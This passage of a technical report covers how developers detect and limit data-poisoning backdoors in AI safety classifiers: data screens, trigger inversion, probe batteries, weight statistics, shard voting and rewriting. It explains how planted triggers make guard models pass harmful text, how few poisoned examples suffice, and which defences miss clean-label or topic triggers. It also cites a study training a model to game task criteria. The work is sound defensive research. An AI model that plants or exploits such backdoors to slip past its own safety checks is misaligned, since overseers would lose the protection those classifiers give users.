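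Activation clustering normally uses the last layer, where poisoned examples may be hard to separate from harmless ones. In the guard model that Huang and colleagues backdoored, the trigger made harmful prompts look safe in the later layers. Poisoned training examples that shift in the same way would end up among the ordinary harmless ones. A method called FLARE combines all the layers. In Han and colleagues' tests, it cut the attacks' success rate to 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the retrained model classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly.

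Existing detectors also implicitly assume balanced training sets, as *RPP* (2026) points out. A constitutional training set might well contain many more examples on some subjects than on others, and detectors could flag these natural differences as anomalies.

### Influence and training dynamics

Influence methods estimate how a trained model would change if one example were missing. For a training example z and a test input x, the estimated change in the model's error on x is

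(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest as the model's weights change, and H describes how sharply the training error curves. A large negative value means that removing z would reduce the error on x.

The developer can trace a backdoor this way only with an input x that contains the trigger. Influence estimates are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious miss than for screening a dataset in advance.

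They also tend to understate the effect of a group of poisoned examples, because the backdoor still works when only one is removed. On the Llama formula, removing one of 32 poisoned examples from a set of 33,000 lowers the backdoor's success rate only from 79% to 78%, while removing all 32 lowers it to almost zero. A developer who ranked examples by their individual effects might therefore miss the poisoned ones.

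Looking for poisoned examples by tracking the model's confidence during training takes less computation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that a model's confidence in poisoned examples changes more than usual early in training, because it learns the trigger quickly. They took the 5% of examples on which the model's confidence varied most and assumed that the most common label among them was the attacker's target. Their defence was much weaker without this step, and the attacks' success rates on the hate-speech data rose by 10 to 84 percentage points.

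With 20% of the data poisoned, that top 5% could consist entirely of poisoned examples. In a training set of 33,000, the top 5% would contain 1,650 examples, at most 32 of them poisoned, so the most common label among them would reveal little.

A developer could instead record the error on each example the first time it appears in training. A harmful text labeled "harmless" should produce a large error until the classifier has seen enough poison to learn the exception, so at least the first few poisoned examples should stand out. This takes almost no extra work but seems to be untested on guard models. It would probably give many false alarms before the classifier has learned its task.

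### Comparing examples with confirmed poison

Once reviewers have found one or two poisoned examples, a program can look for others like them. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for this situation. It compares every unchecked example with a small set of examples that people have confirmed to be clean or poisoned. The estimated probability that example i is poisoned is

g(i) = Σⱼ exp(λ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(λ · sim(i, j)),

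where j runs over the confirmed examples and gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean data. The similarity, sim(i, j), is at most 1, and λ determines how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes an example if g(i) is at least 0.5. The features come from a model trained on a separate dataset, so the attacker's examples can't distort them.

The main tests used only 22 confirmed images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. If an unchecked image is equally similar to all the clean ones, SAGE removes it only if its extra similarity to the poisoned pair, multiplied by λ, reaches ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

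Against attacks aimed at a single image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in every setting. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these were at most about 1% of all the clean images. If it flagged clean examples at the same rates in a training set of 33,000 with 32 poisoned examples, it would raise about 180 to 340 false alarms, which reviewers could read in a day or less.

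SAGE did less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of the four attacks from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%. Its false alarms also rose from about 200 images to between 1,500 and 2,200 when the confirmed clean examples did not cover the classes evenly. For a constitutional classifier, the confirmed clean examples should presumably cover every rule in the constitution.

The method depends on people recognising some poison first, for example by reading samples. This can be hard with images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. A harmful text labelled "harmless" should be easier for an expert to recognise. SAGE may also miss poison with a second, different trigger, because nothing in the confirmed poison would resemble it.

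### When every label is correct

Clean-label poisoning uses no false labels. The attacker puts the trigger only in examples for which the desired label is correct, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. For a guard model, these would be innocent texts correctly labeled "harmless". Relabeling, cross-validation and neighbour checks would not flag them.

In a clean-label attack, the classifier can already recognize the poisoned texts as harmless from their content, so training does less to teach it the trigger. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with false labels, but stealthier.

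Clean-label attacks can be very effective. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, an attack called ProAttack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several text-classification benchmarks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. The attack used one instruction prompt for the poisoned examples and another for the rest, without changing the labels or the text itself. ONION and three other defences did not consistently stop it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks.

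The string search may be an exception, because it doesn't need any label to be wrong. If all the poisoned examples share an unusual prompt, that prompt appears under only one label. Anomalies in the data can also reveal the attack. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines an attack on malware classifiers, where, as with guard models, the attacker wants something harmful to pass as benign. It uses outlier detection, spectral signatures and clustering to measure how the choice of trigger affects the chance of detection. Those classifiers work on lists of file properties, though, so methods that detect unusual combinations of properties may not detect unusual sentences.

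### Poison that works only in combination

Examining a batch of data separately from the rest can also make it look safer than it is. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming the criteria for a task, all with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour and served as the trigger. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training.

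The researchers then used a training set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were poisoned. The rest were clean answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. The misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the trigger prompt but was only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. A developer who tested the poisoned batch by training a model on it alone would have seen little reason for concern.

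The explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which of them calls for the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones closely and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76.

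This matters for constitutional classifiers because their pipelines generate harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, which may supply the contrast that strengthens a backdoor. But the only classifier in the study was a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. Training it on poisoned images of 0 to 4 gave it a backdoor for those digits without extra clean data. The trigger worked only 9.8% of the time on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were never poisoned, but adding clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The simplest backdoor in a guard model would therefore probably work without the effect of clean data, but that effect may matter more for how far the backdoor spreads to other kinds of harmful content.

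A team that tests a contractor's delivery should mix it with the existing training set before training a trial classifier. The team should also estimate influence on the combined set, since an example's effect in one dataset may not carry over to another. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026) that some poison survives even strong filters.

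### Which methods researchers have tested on guard models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have screened a guard model's whole training set for a planted backdoor. Bowers and colleagues did not try it, and Huang and colleagues screened only submitted jailbreaks. The evidence for each method comes mostly from other kinds of model.

| Method | Evidence from guard models | Evidence from other models |
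|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Avinash and colleagues corrected honest errors in a guard model's data | *GUARD* proposes a similar check for code-writing models |
| Cross-validation and neighbour checks | None found | Images |
| String counts | None found | None found in recent tests |
| Perplexity | None found | Text classifiers, including one for hate speech, and larger language models |
| Activation clustering and spectral methods | None found | Images and malware |
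| Influence estimates | None found | None found in recent tests |
| Training dynamics | None found | Text classifiers |
| Comparison with confirmed poison | None found | Images |

A developer can fill some of these gaps with the planted examples used to test human reviewers. The developer would add 32 of them to a copy of the training set, run the screen, remove what it flags, and train a throwaway classifier on the rest. If the planted trigger still works on that classifier, the screen has failed, however high its detection score. The developer should repeat the test with several kinds of trigger, then delete both the copy and the classifier.

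## Testing a trained classifier for a hidden trigger

A developer who has screened the training data, or who received the classifier from someone else, can still check the classifier itself for a backdoor. Ordinary red-teaming will probably miss it, so the developer can search systematically for the trigger or look for traces that poisoning leaves in the weights.

### Working backwards from the behaviour

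Trigger inversion is a search for a short string that turns many harmful texts from flagged to passed. The developer collects n harmful texts that the classifier flags, adds a candidate string c to each of them, and calculates

r(c) = (number of texts that pass once c is added) / n.

If r(c) is close to 1, then c is the trigger, part of it, or some other weakness the developer would want to know about. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where a 2019 method called Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign pictures of every kind to one chosen class.

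The pass rate r(c) is a blunt measure, because a candidate can lower every score without getting a single text below the threshold. A finer one uses the log-odds of the classifier's score, L(x) = ln(s(x) / (1 − s(x))), and averages how far they fall:

Δ(c) = (1/n) · Σ [L(xᵢ) − L(xᵢ + c)].

If a candidate trigger lowers a score from 0.9999 to 0.999, the classifier still flags the text, but the log-odds drop by 2.3. A search program can use drops like this to guide its search for the trigger.

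A hidden trigger is easier to search for in a classifier with two labels than in a model that writes text. A backdoored text generator might do anything when its trigger appears, so the defender has to guess what to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a LessWrong post that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, partly because many harmless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish, work like triggers in ordinary models.

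With a guard model, the developer knows what the trigger is meant to do, which is to get harmful text past the model. The model's score also shows at once whether a candidate trigger worked, whereas a text generator has to write an answer that another model then judges. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, likewise say that trigger inversion may work for classifiers with few labels but works poorly for language models, which often choose between more than 32,000 tokens. To look for poisoning that instead makes a classifier block chosen harmless queries, the developer can start from harmless texts and search for strings that get them flagged.

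### Partial matches

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Bowers and colleagues' trigger contains a random string of 20 letters and digits, and trying every such string at a billion guesses a second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. A search can therefore succeed only if strings that partly match the trigger also lower the classifier's scores.

Suppose every correct character in the right place lowers the scores a little. A program can try all 62 characters in the first position, keep the best one, and repeat this for each later position. It will find the whole 20-character string after at most 62 × 20 = 1,240 guesses. This is the best case, since real classifiers process tokens instead of characters, and the first correct token may have no measurable effect.

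Bullwinkel and colleagues trained text generators to write a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tested them with random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models also responded often to partial triggers, especially those with three or more tokens, but Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. The researchers saw no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method. They also warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

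Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model could also guess the trigger, choosing each phrase to try based on how the earlier ones changed the classifier's probabilities. Nobody appears to have tested this on a guard model, but it should work better for triggers made of ordinary words, topics or styles than for random strings, because a language model is no better than chance at guessing the next character of a random string.

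### What a clean control is for

Every classifier has some strings that fool it, whether or not anyone has poisoned it. To tell a planted trigger from an ordinary adversarial string, the developer needs a control classifier that doesn't have the same backdoor. Retraining on the same data with a new seed won't produce one, because the new classifier would learn the backdoor too. The control has to be trained on data the attacker couldn't reach, such as data from a fresh run of the pipeline by different people. It may have a backdoor of its own, as long as the trigger is different.

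With a fixed list of candidate strings, the developer can simply try the same strings on the suspect classifier and on the controls. A search that adapts to the suspect classifier's scores needs more care, because the best string it finds will usually work less well on any other classifier, even if both are clean. The developer therefore has to repeat the whole search on each control and compare how well the best strings work. The developer also has to retest the best strings on new harmful texts, because a string that comes out best among thousands does so partly by luck.

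If the suspect classifier is clean and otherwise comparable with m clean controls, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is

1 / (m + 1).

That is 20% with four controls, and reducing it to 5% takes 19. Few developers will train 19 extra classifiers, so most will have to rely on the size of the difference between the suspect classifier and the controls. For example, if a string gets 95% of harmful texts past the suspect classifier and 4% past each of three controls, the difference is large enough that a significance test is unnecessary.

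### Probe batteries

A probe battery is a fixed list of phrases that a tester tries without knowing the trigger. In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Lelle tested this approach on a classifier that does much the same job as a guard model. Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B with LoRA to label prompts as prompt injections or benign, adding 25 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. The poisoned classifier labeled every injection with the trigger as benign, and its accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 96%, the same as without the poison.

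The trigger was a citation of a numbered internet standard. The classifier responded almost as strongly to citations of other standards in the same series, passing 92% of injections that contained them. It passed only 20% of injections that contained similar citations of standards from other bodies. It had apparently learned to react to the series abbreviation rather than to technical citations in general.

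Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same kind of poisoned examples, learned to react to the first word of the trigger instead. In the two Llama classifiers with strong backdoors, probes that began with the same letters as that word worked 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other probes. A tester can't easily predict which part of a trigger a classifier will learn, so the battery needs varied probes.

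Lelle summarises the results with two statistics. If r(p) is the share of harmful prompts that pass once probe p is added, then

outlier gap = (highest r(p)) − (average r(p)), and

mean rate = average r(p).

The gap is large when one probe works much better than the others, which suggests a backdoor that responds to a narrow range of phrases. The mean rate rises when many probes work. The table shows both measures for three classifiers tested with 21 probes, one of which was the trigger.

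| Poisoned examples | Highest r(p) | Mean rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

For the main test, Lelle used four clean classifiers and 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set the threshold for each statistic at the highest score of any clean classifier. When the battery included other citations from the same series, but not the trigger itself, both statistics flagged all 30 poisoned classifiers. Without any such citations, the gap flagged 25 (83%) and the mean rate flagged 26 (87%). All the missed classifiers were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor.

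Lelle reports no false positives at these thresholds, but that follows from how the thresholds were set. A fifth clean classifier would have had a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four. The margin is also thin because, with only 60 harmful test prompts, a classifier exceeds the gap threshold once a single probe gets about two of them through. In a later experiment with a larger battery, a clean classifier had a gap of 0.031, which would have been a false alarm at the main threshold of 0.025.

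The outlier gap failed to detect a second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, this trigger worked 79% of the time on average. The poisoned classifiers responded to close variants of the phrase but to almost nothing else. When the battery included none of those variants, three poisoned classifiers had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The mean rate did slightly better. It was above its threshold for two of the three poisoned classifiers and right at it for the third.

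The backdoor that Bowers and colleagues planted also weakened their classifiers against other prompt injections, so probes containing fake instructions might have exposed it. A developer can't count on other triggers having this side effect.

Lelle also ran a small trial of trigger inversion. A program tried 64 random six-token prefixes, then improved the best ones by changing one token at a time, guided by the difference between the scores for the two labels. The results separated three poisoned classifiers from three clean ones perfectly. This is perhaps the most encouraging finding in the paper, because the program had no information about the trigger, but a search that worked no better than chance would still rank all three poisoned classifiers above the clean ones one time in 20. Lelle describes these backdoors as being at full strength, but they were made with 15 poisoned examples,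 which gave a success rate of only 31% elsewhere in the paper.

### Trying tokens one at a time

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of trigger recovery. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matched clean controls. Most of the backdoored models write text, but some are prompted to act as safety classifiers and give a one-word verdict. In these classifiers, the trigger changes the verdict on a harmful message from unsafe to safe. Poison made up 10% of the training data for most of the backdoored models, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% in the training sets where Bowers and colleagues found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor.

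The method that worked best was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 harmful prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. That takes

24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million

classifications. A classifier that handled 1,000 short texts a second would finish in an hour.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the candidate list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. Knowing the trigger and its position matters little if the trigger is a single token, because a developer can try the entire vocabulary in several positions. Searching for longer triggers takes far more time. The same classifier would need almost three years to try every ordered pair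 of those 24,000 tokens.

Across all backdoor types, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The next table covers only the safety classifiers. The two percentages describe the strongest backdoor in each base model. Hughes and colleagues measured these percentages separately from the token ranking, so the two may not match exactly.

| Base model | Harmful prompts passed with trigger | Passed without trigger | Result of the token ranking |
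|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 13% | Trigger stood out |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1% | Trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 14% | Trigger ranked 23rd |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 1% | Backdoor too weak to matter |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70% | 0% | Trigger stood out |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 8% | Trigger stood out |

The ranking clearly identified the trigger in three of the five base models where the backdoor worked. The matched clean controls for those three had no comparable outlier. This result is weaker than the paper's abstract claims, which is that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

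The ranking couldn't identify the trigger in Qwen3-4B because almost any added token got harmful prompts through. A developer would hardly need to identify it, though, since a guard model that fails when someone adds a random token is unfit for use. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that any model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. For OLMo-3-7B, 22 other candidates did better than the trigger, and the developer would have to try them on a clean control to learn whether the weakness came from the poison or from ordinary fine-tuning.

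A tester doesn't have to guess a topic trigger exactly. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned one American politician under various names. The names of two other politicians then had the same effect, up to 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues' topic backdoor was similarly broad. Testing a few hundred topics could therefore detect many possible topic triggers.

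Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient search, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a particular output more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. But the searches they describe aimed to make the model comply with requests or to change its refusals or sentiment. Gradient search might still work on a guard model, where it could directly raise the probability of the "safe" label.

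To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depends on particular weights. If σ₁(x) is the strength of that dependence for prompt x, the ratio for a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(x + c) / σ₁(x).

Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, while most jailbreak strings stayed above 0.8. In their post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this idea recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient search recovered none. They describe the measure only for refusal and sentiment. To adapt it to a guard model, a developer would need a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless text, like the one Huang and colleagues calculated.

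### Getting candidates from the model or from the data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft extracts candidate triggers from the model itself, so it doesn't need a list of them. This is possible because language models tend to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, lets it continue the text under 510 different settings, and collects the strings that recur in the output.

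The scanner then ranks these strings by three signs of a trigger: the model gives the trigger little attention when processing the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its usual answer becomes improbable. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to write a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, although all the backdoors used fixed trigger phrases.

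The method probably doesn't transfer directly to a constitutional classifier. A classifier that outputs only a score can't reproduce its training data. One that generates text could in principle do so, but it may have memorised little of the training texts if the developer trained it to predict only the labels. Two of the three signs also depend on the text that the model generates, and a classifier may generate only one word.

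A developer who still has the training set can search it for the trigger instead of relying on the classifier's memory. The poisoned examples usually contain the trigger, so the developer can put every recurring string in the data on the candidate list. This makes it reasonable to assume, as Hughes and colleagues do, that the list includes the trigger. Suppose that 20,000 strings each occur in at least eight examples, nearly always with the label "harmless". Testing each string on 150 harmful texts would show which ones change the classifier's verdict, which counting alone can't show. This would take 3 million classifications.

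This combination seems untested. Like string counting, it would miss Huang and colleagues' topic backdoor. It would also fail if someone deleted the poison from the stored data after training, although the file would then no longer match the approved hash.

### Traces in the weights

Anyone who has the matrices that LoRA adds can examine them without running the classifier, so they don't need to know the trigger. The matrices come in pairs, and the product of each pair, ΔW = BA, is the change to one of the original weight matrices. Lelle calculated the size of each ΔW as

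f = ‖ΔW‖ / √(d_in · d_out),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. The test statistic was the standard deviation of f across all 196 matrices that LoRA had changed.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this statistic perfectly separated the 30 poisoned classifiers from the four clean ones (AUROC 1.00). For the 7-billion-parameter version, with 19 poisoned classifiers and four clean ones, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four of the clean classifiers' standard deviations in the smaller model but by only about a quarter of one standard deviation in the larger model, where the random seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did. None of Lelle's other weight statistics had an AUROC above 0.70 for the larger model.

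On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic failed, but the average of f separated three poisoned classifiers from three clean ones. Lelle compared ten statistics on these six classifiers, and each had a one-in-ten chance of separating them in one direction or the other by luck. The thresholds depend on the LoRA rank. A threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the poisoned classifiers at rank 8 and all of the clean ones at rank 32.

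In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) got much better results with much more preparation. For each of four matrices that LoRA had changed in one layer, they computed five statistics, including the matrix's overall size and how far a single direction dominated it. A simple model trained on these 20 numbers then estimated whether the adapter (the file of added matrices) was poisoned. It made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

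Although the method flagged none of the 50 clean adapters, its false positive rate could still be about 6%. The larger obstacle is that it needs 500 labeled adapters for each base model, 100 of them deliberately poisoned. That might be practical for a website that hosts thousands of adapters, but a developer with one classifier to approve would have to train hundreds more. In addition, the clean adapters in the final test were trained to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or answer questions, not to classify text.

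The two studies differ on which traces to look for. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of ΔW was among the weakest clues and the dominance of one direction among the stronger ones, while Lelle found roughly the opposite. Both studies also depend on LoRA. A developer who fine-tuned all the weights could subtract the base model's weights to get ΔW, but neither study tested this.

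### An order for the tests

Developers can use planted poison to measure how well these tests work, as they can with reviewers and automatic screens. Someone outside the test team trains a few throwaway classifiers with known backdoors and gives them to the team without revealing the triggers. A test that finds none of the backdoors isn't worth running on the real classifier.

The developer should start with the tests that take the least effort. If the system uses several classifiers, the developer should test each one separately, because another classifier could catch the harmful texts that the backdoored one misses and so hide the backdoor.

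| Order | Test | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recurring strings from the training set, plus a few hundred probes covering topics, styles, citations and fake instructions | A candidate gets most new harmful texts past the classifier |
| 2 | Every token in the vocabulary, at the start, middle and end of each text | The same, or random tokens often get harmful texts through |
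| 3 | An adaptive search that uses the raw scores, including guesses by a language model, repeated on each clean control | The best string gets most new harmful texts through |
| 4 | Weight statistics compared with those of the controls | None by itself, but an outlier justifies a longer search |

The second test is practical even with a large vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, three positions and 20 harmful texts, it takes 6 million classifications, or less than two hours at 1,000 a second. The developer can then retest the best few hundred tokens on more texts.

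The developer should not deploy the classifier if a string gets most harmful texts past it, even if the string works equally well on the clean controls. A string that works equally well on the controls probably isn't a planted trigger, but an outsider could find it and use it as a universal jailbreak. A string that works only on the suspect classifier is strong evidence of a backdoor, and the developer should investigate the training data and everyone who could have changed it. A small difference between the suspect classifier and the controls, such as two extra misses among 60 prompts, only justifies repeating the test with more prompts.

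How much a negative result should reassure the developer depends on how many of the known backdoors the tests found. Let q be the probability of a backdoor before testing and d the share of backdoors that the tests detect. If clean classifiers always pass, the probability that a classifier which has passed still contains a backdoor is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If q = 1%, passing tests that detect 80% of backdoors lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.2%, and passing tests that detect 50% lowers it to 0.5%. The value of d depends on the kind of trigger. For a long random string that allows no partial matches and no longer appears in the stored data, d is close to zero, and the probability stays at about 1% however long the search runs.

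## Limiting the effect of poison and responding to a suspected attack

Reviews, screens and tests can all miss poisoned examples, so a developer should also limit the effect of the missed ones. Some training methods reduce the effect of a few bad examples, and a second safeguard may catch harmful content that a backdoored classifier lets through.

### Splitting the data among many classifiers

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defense that provably limits the damage from poisoning. The defense splits the training set into separate shards, trains one classifier on each and takes the majority vote. A hash of each example determines its shard, so adding an example changes only one shard and therefore at most one vote.

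If a classifiers vote for the winning verdict and b vote against it, the verdict survives any r added examples, where

r = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that a developer uses 101 shards and that, without any poison, 95 of the classifiers would flag a harmful text containing the trigger. Then

r = ⌊(95 − 6) / 2⌋ = 44.

An attacker who added 32 poisoned examples could change at most 32 votes, so the ensemble would still flag the text by at least 63 votes to 38. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the ensemble protects against a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't already fool classifiers trained without poison.

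Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it takes one example out of a shard and may put a new one into another. A vote of 95 to 6 is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 22 altered examples. The developer could raise that number by requiring fewer votes to flag a text. If 31 votes were enough, the attacker would have to change 65 of the 95, which takes at least 33 altered examples. But an attacker could then more easily make the ensemble block harmless text. A harmless text with 6 votes to flag it would need only 25 more to be blocked, instead of 45.

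The main drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data, about 330 examples if 33,000 are split into 101 shards. Bowers and colleagues found that even classifiers trained on 8,000 examples were less robust than those trained on 16,500 or 33,000. Levine and Feizi's results on the CIFAR-10 images show how poorly classifiers trained on small shards can perform.

| Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of the majority vote | Changes that at least half of the test images can withstand |
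|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45% | None, since accuracy is below 50% |

More shards weakened the guarantee here, because the classifiers became so inaccurate that they no longer agreed. But these networks were trained from scratch. In another version, the networks first learned general features from all the images without their labels, and 50 shards then gave 91% accuracy. That version's guarantee covers only changed labels. A classifier fine-tuned from a language model also starts with general features, so small shards may reduce its accuracy less. It would keep the full guarantee as long as the attacker couldn't alter the base model. This approach seems untested on guard models.

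Better voting schemes probably can't remove this drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, plain partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn as much as possible from each example. Improving the base model may therefore help more than improving the voting scheme.

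A developer who doesn't need the guarantee could use far fewer shards. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can change a classifier's verdict, but real backdoors usually take more. With 11 shards of 3,000 examples, an attacker would have to backdoor six classifiers. If each backdoor took 32 poisoned examples, the attacker would need 192. A reviewer would then need to read only about 510 random examples, instead of 2,950, for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

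An attacker who knows the hash function can reword each example until it lands in the right shard, so the developer should use a hash with a secret key. Without the key, the attacker would need roughly 350 examples to get enough of them into six shards.

Running 11 classifiers on every text takes a lot of compute, but probes on the guarded model's activations add almost none. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more data didn't improve it. Three probes trained on separate quarters might therefore each work about as well as one trained on all the data, and an attacker would have to backdoor two of them. Nobody appears to have tried this against poisoning.

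### Rewriting the training text

Another defence rewrites every training text before training starts. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) give a language model each text to rewrite, along with similar harmless texts that a program finds in a trusted collection. The new version should lose both the harmful content and any oddly worded trigger.

They tested this on four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and five kinds of backdoor. Without a defence, the triggers worked 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting reduced this to 30.7%, or to 40.2% if the rewriting model didn't see the harmless texts. In the one attack they timed, rewriting increased the total time for preparing the data, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. The added time is small, but a backdoor that works on three requests in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

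Without changes, the method doesn't suit a classifier's training set. If the rewriting model made every text harmless, the examples labeled "harmful" would become mislabeled harmless texts, like those in Huang and colleagues' attack.

Rewriting only the examples labeled "harmless" would avoid that problem. It would also turn the simplest poisoned examples into harmless texts with correct labels. But the rewriting model's style would appear only under that label, so the classifier could learn to treat the style as a sign of safety, and the developer would have accidentally created a backdoor.

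It would be safer to have one model paraphrase both halves without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing would probably remove a trigger that is a random string, but not one that is a topic. It would also remove the ciphers and jailbreaks that the classifier has to learn to recognise, so it has to come before augmentation and would miss any poison added later. The paraphrasing model might also follow instructions hidden in the text.

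### Whether low-rank fine-tuning protects a classifier

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but suffers more from untargeted poisoning. In their analysis, LoRA's small matrices give the model fewer ways to adapt to unusual examples. The analysis assumes an extremely wide network in which only one layer differs between the two methods, but the paper also reports experiments that agree with it.

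LoRA doesn't stop these attacks, even if it is the more resistant of the two. Bowers and colleagues used LoRA for the Qwen classifiers they backdoored with 32 examples, and Huang and colleagues used it for theirs.

A lower rank may make a backdoor harder to install. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle got a backdoor success rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was between 95% and 97% at every rank, so lowering the rank had little effect on accuracy in this task. But if each request had an independent 53% chance of success, an attacker who sent two would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker could also plant more poisoned examples.

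The choice of base model made a larger difference. Five poisoned examples had no effect on Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model but produced a 58% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter version. A developer who lowered the rank and moved to a larger model could well make the classifier easier to poison.

In other experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer in German after a trigger, and it learned the backdoor at every rank they tried, from 1 to 64. It didn't learn the backdoor when they replaced the usual optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) with a simpler one. But in a different experiment, a Qwen model trained with the simpler optimizer learned the unwanted behaviour without tying it to the trigger. A developer should choose the rank and the optimizer for how well the classifier works, and not count either as a defence.

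### When a second safeguard helps

A second classifier helps against a backdoor only if it receives the harmful text and hasn't learned the same exception. The January 2026 cascade fails the first condition if the backdoor is in the probe, because exchanges that the probe scores as harmless never reach the second classifier.

A backdoor in the second stage could also be enough, because the system averages the two raw scores. Suppose that the system flags an exchange when the combined score is above 0. The scores here are invented for illustration. If a clean probe gives a harmful exchange 4 and a clean classifier gives it 5, the combined score is

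0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45,

and the system flags it. If a backdoored classifier gives it −5 instead, the combined score is

0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.05,

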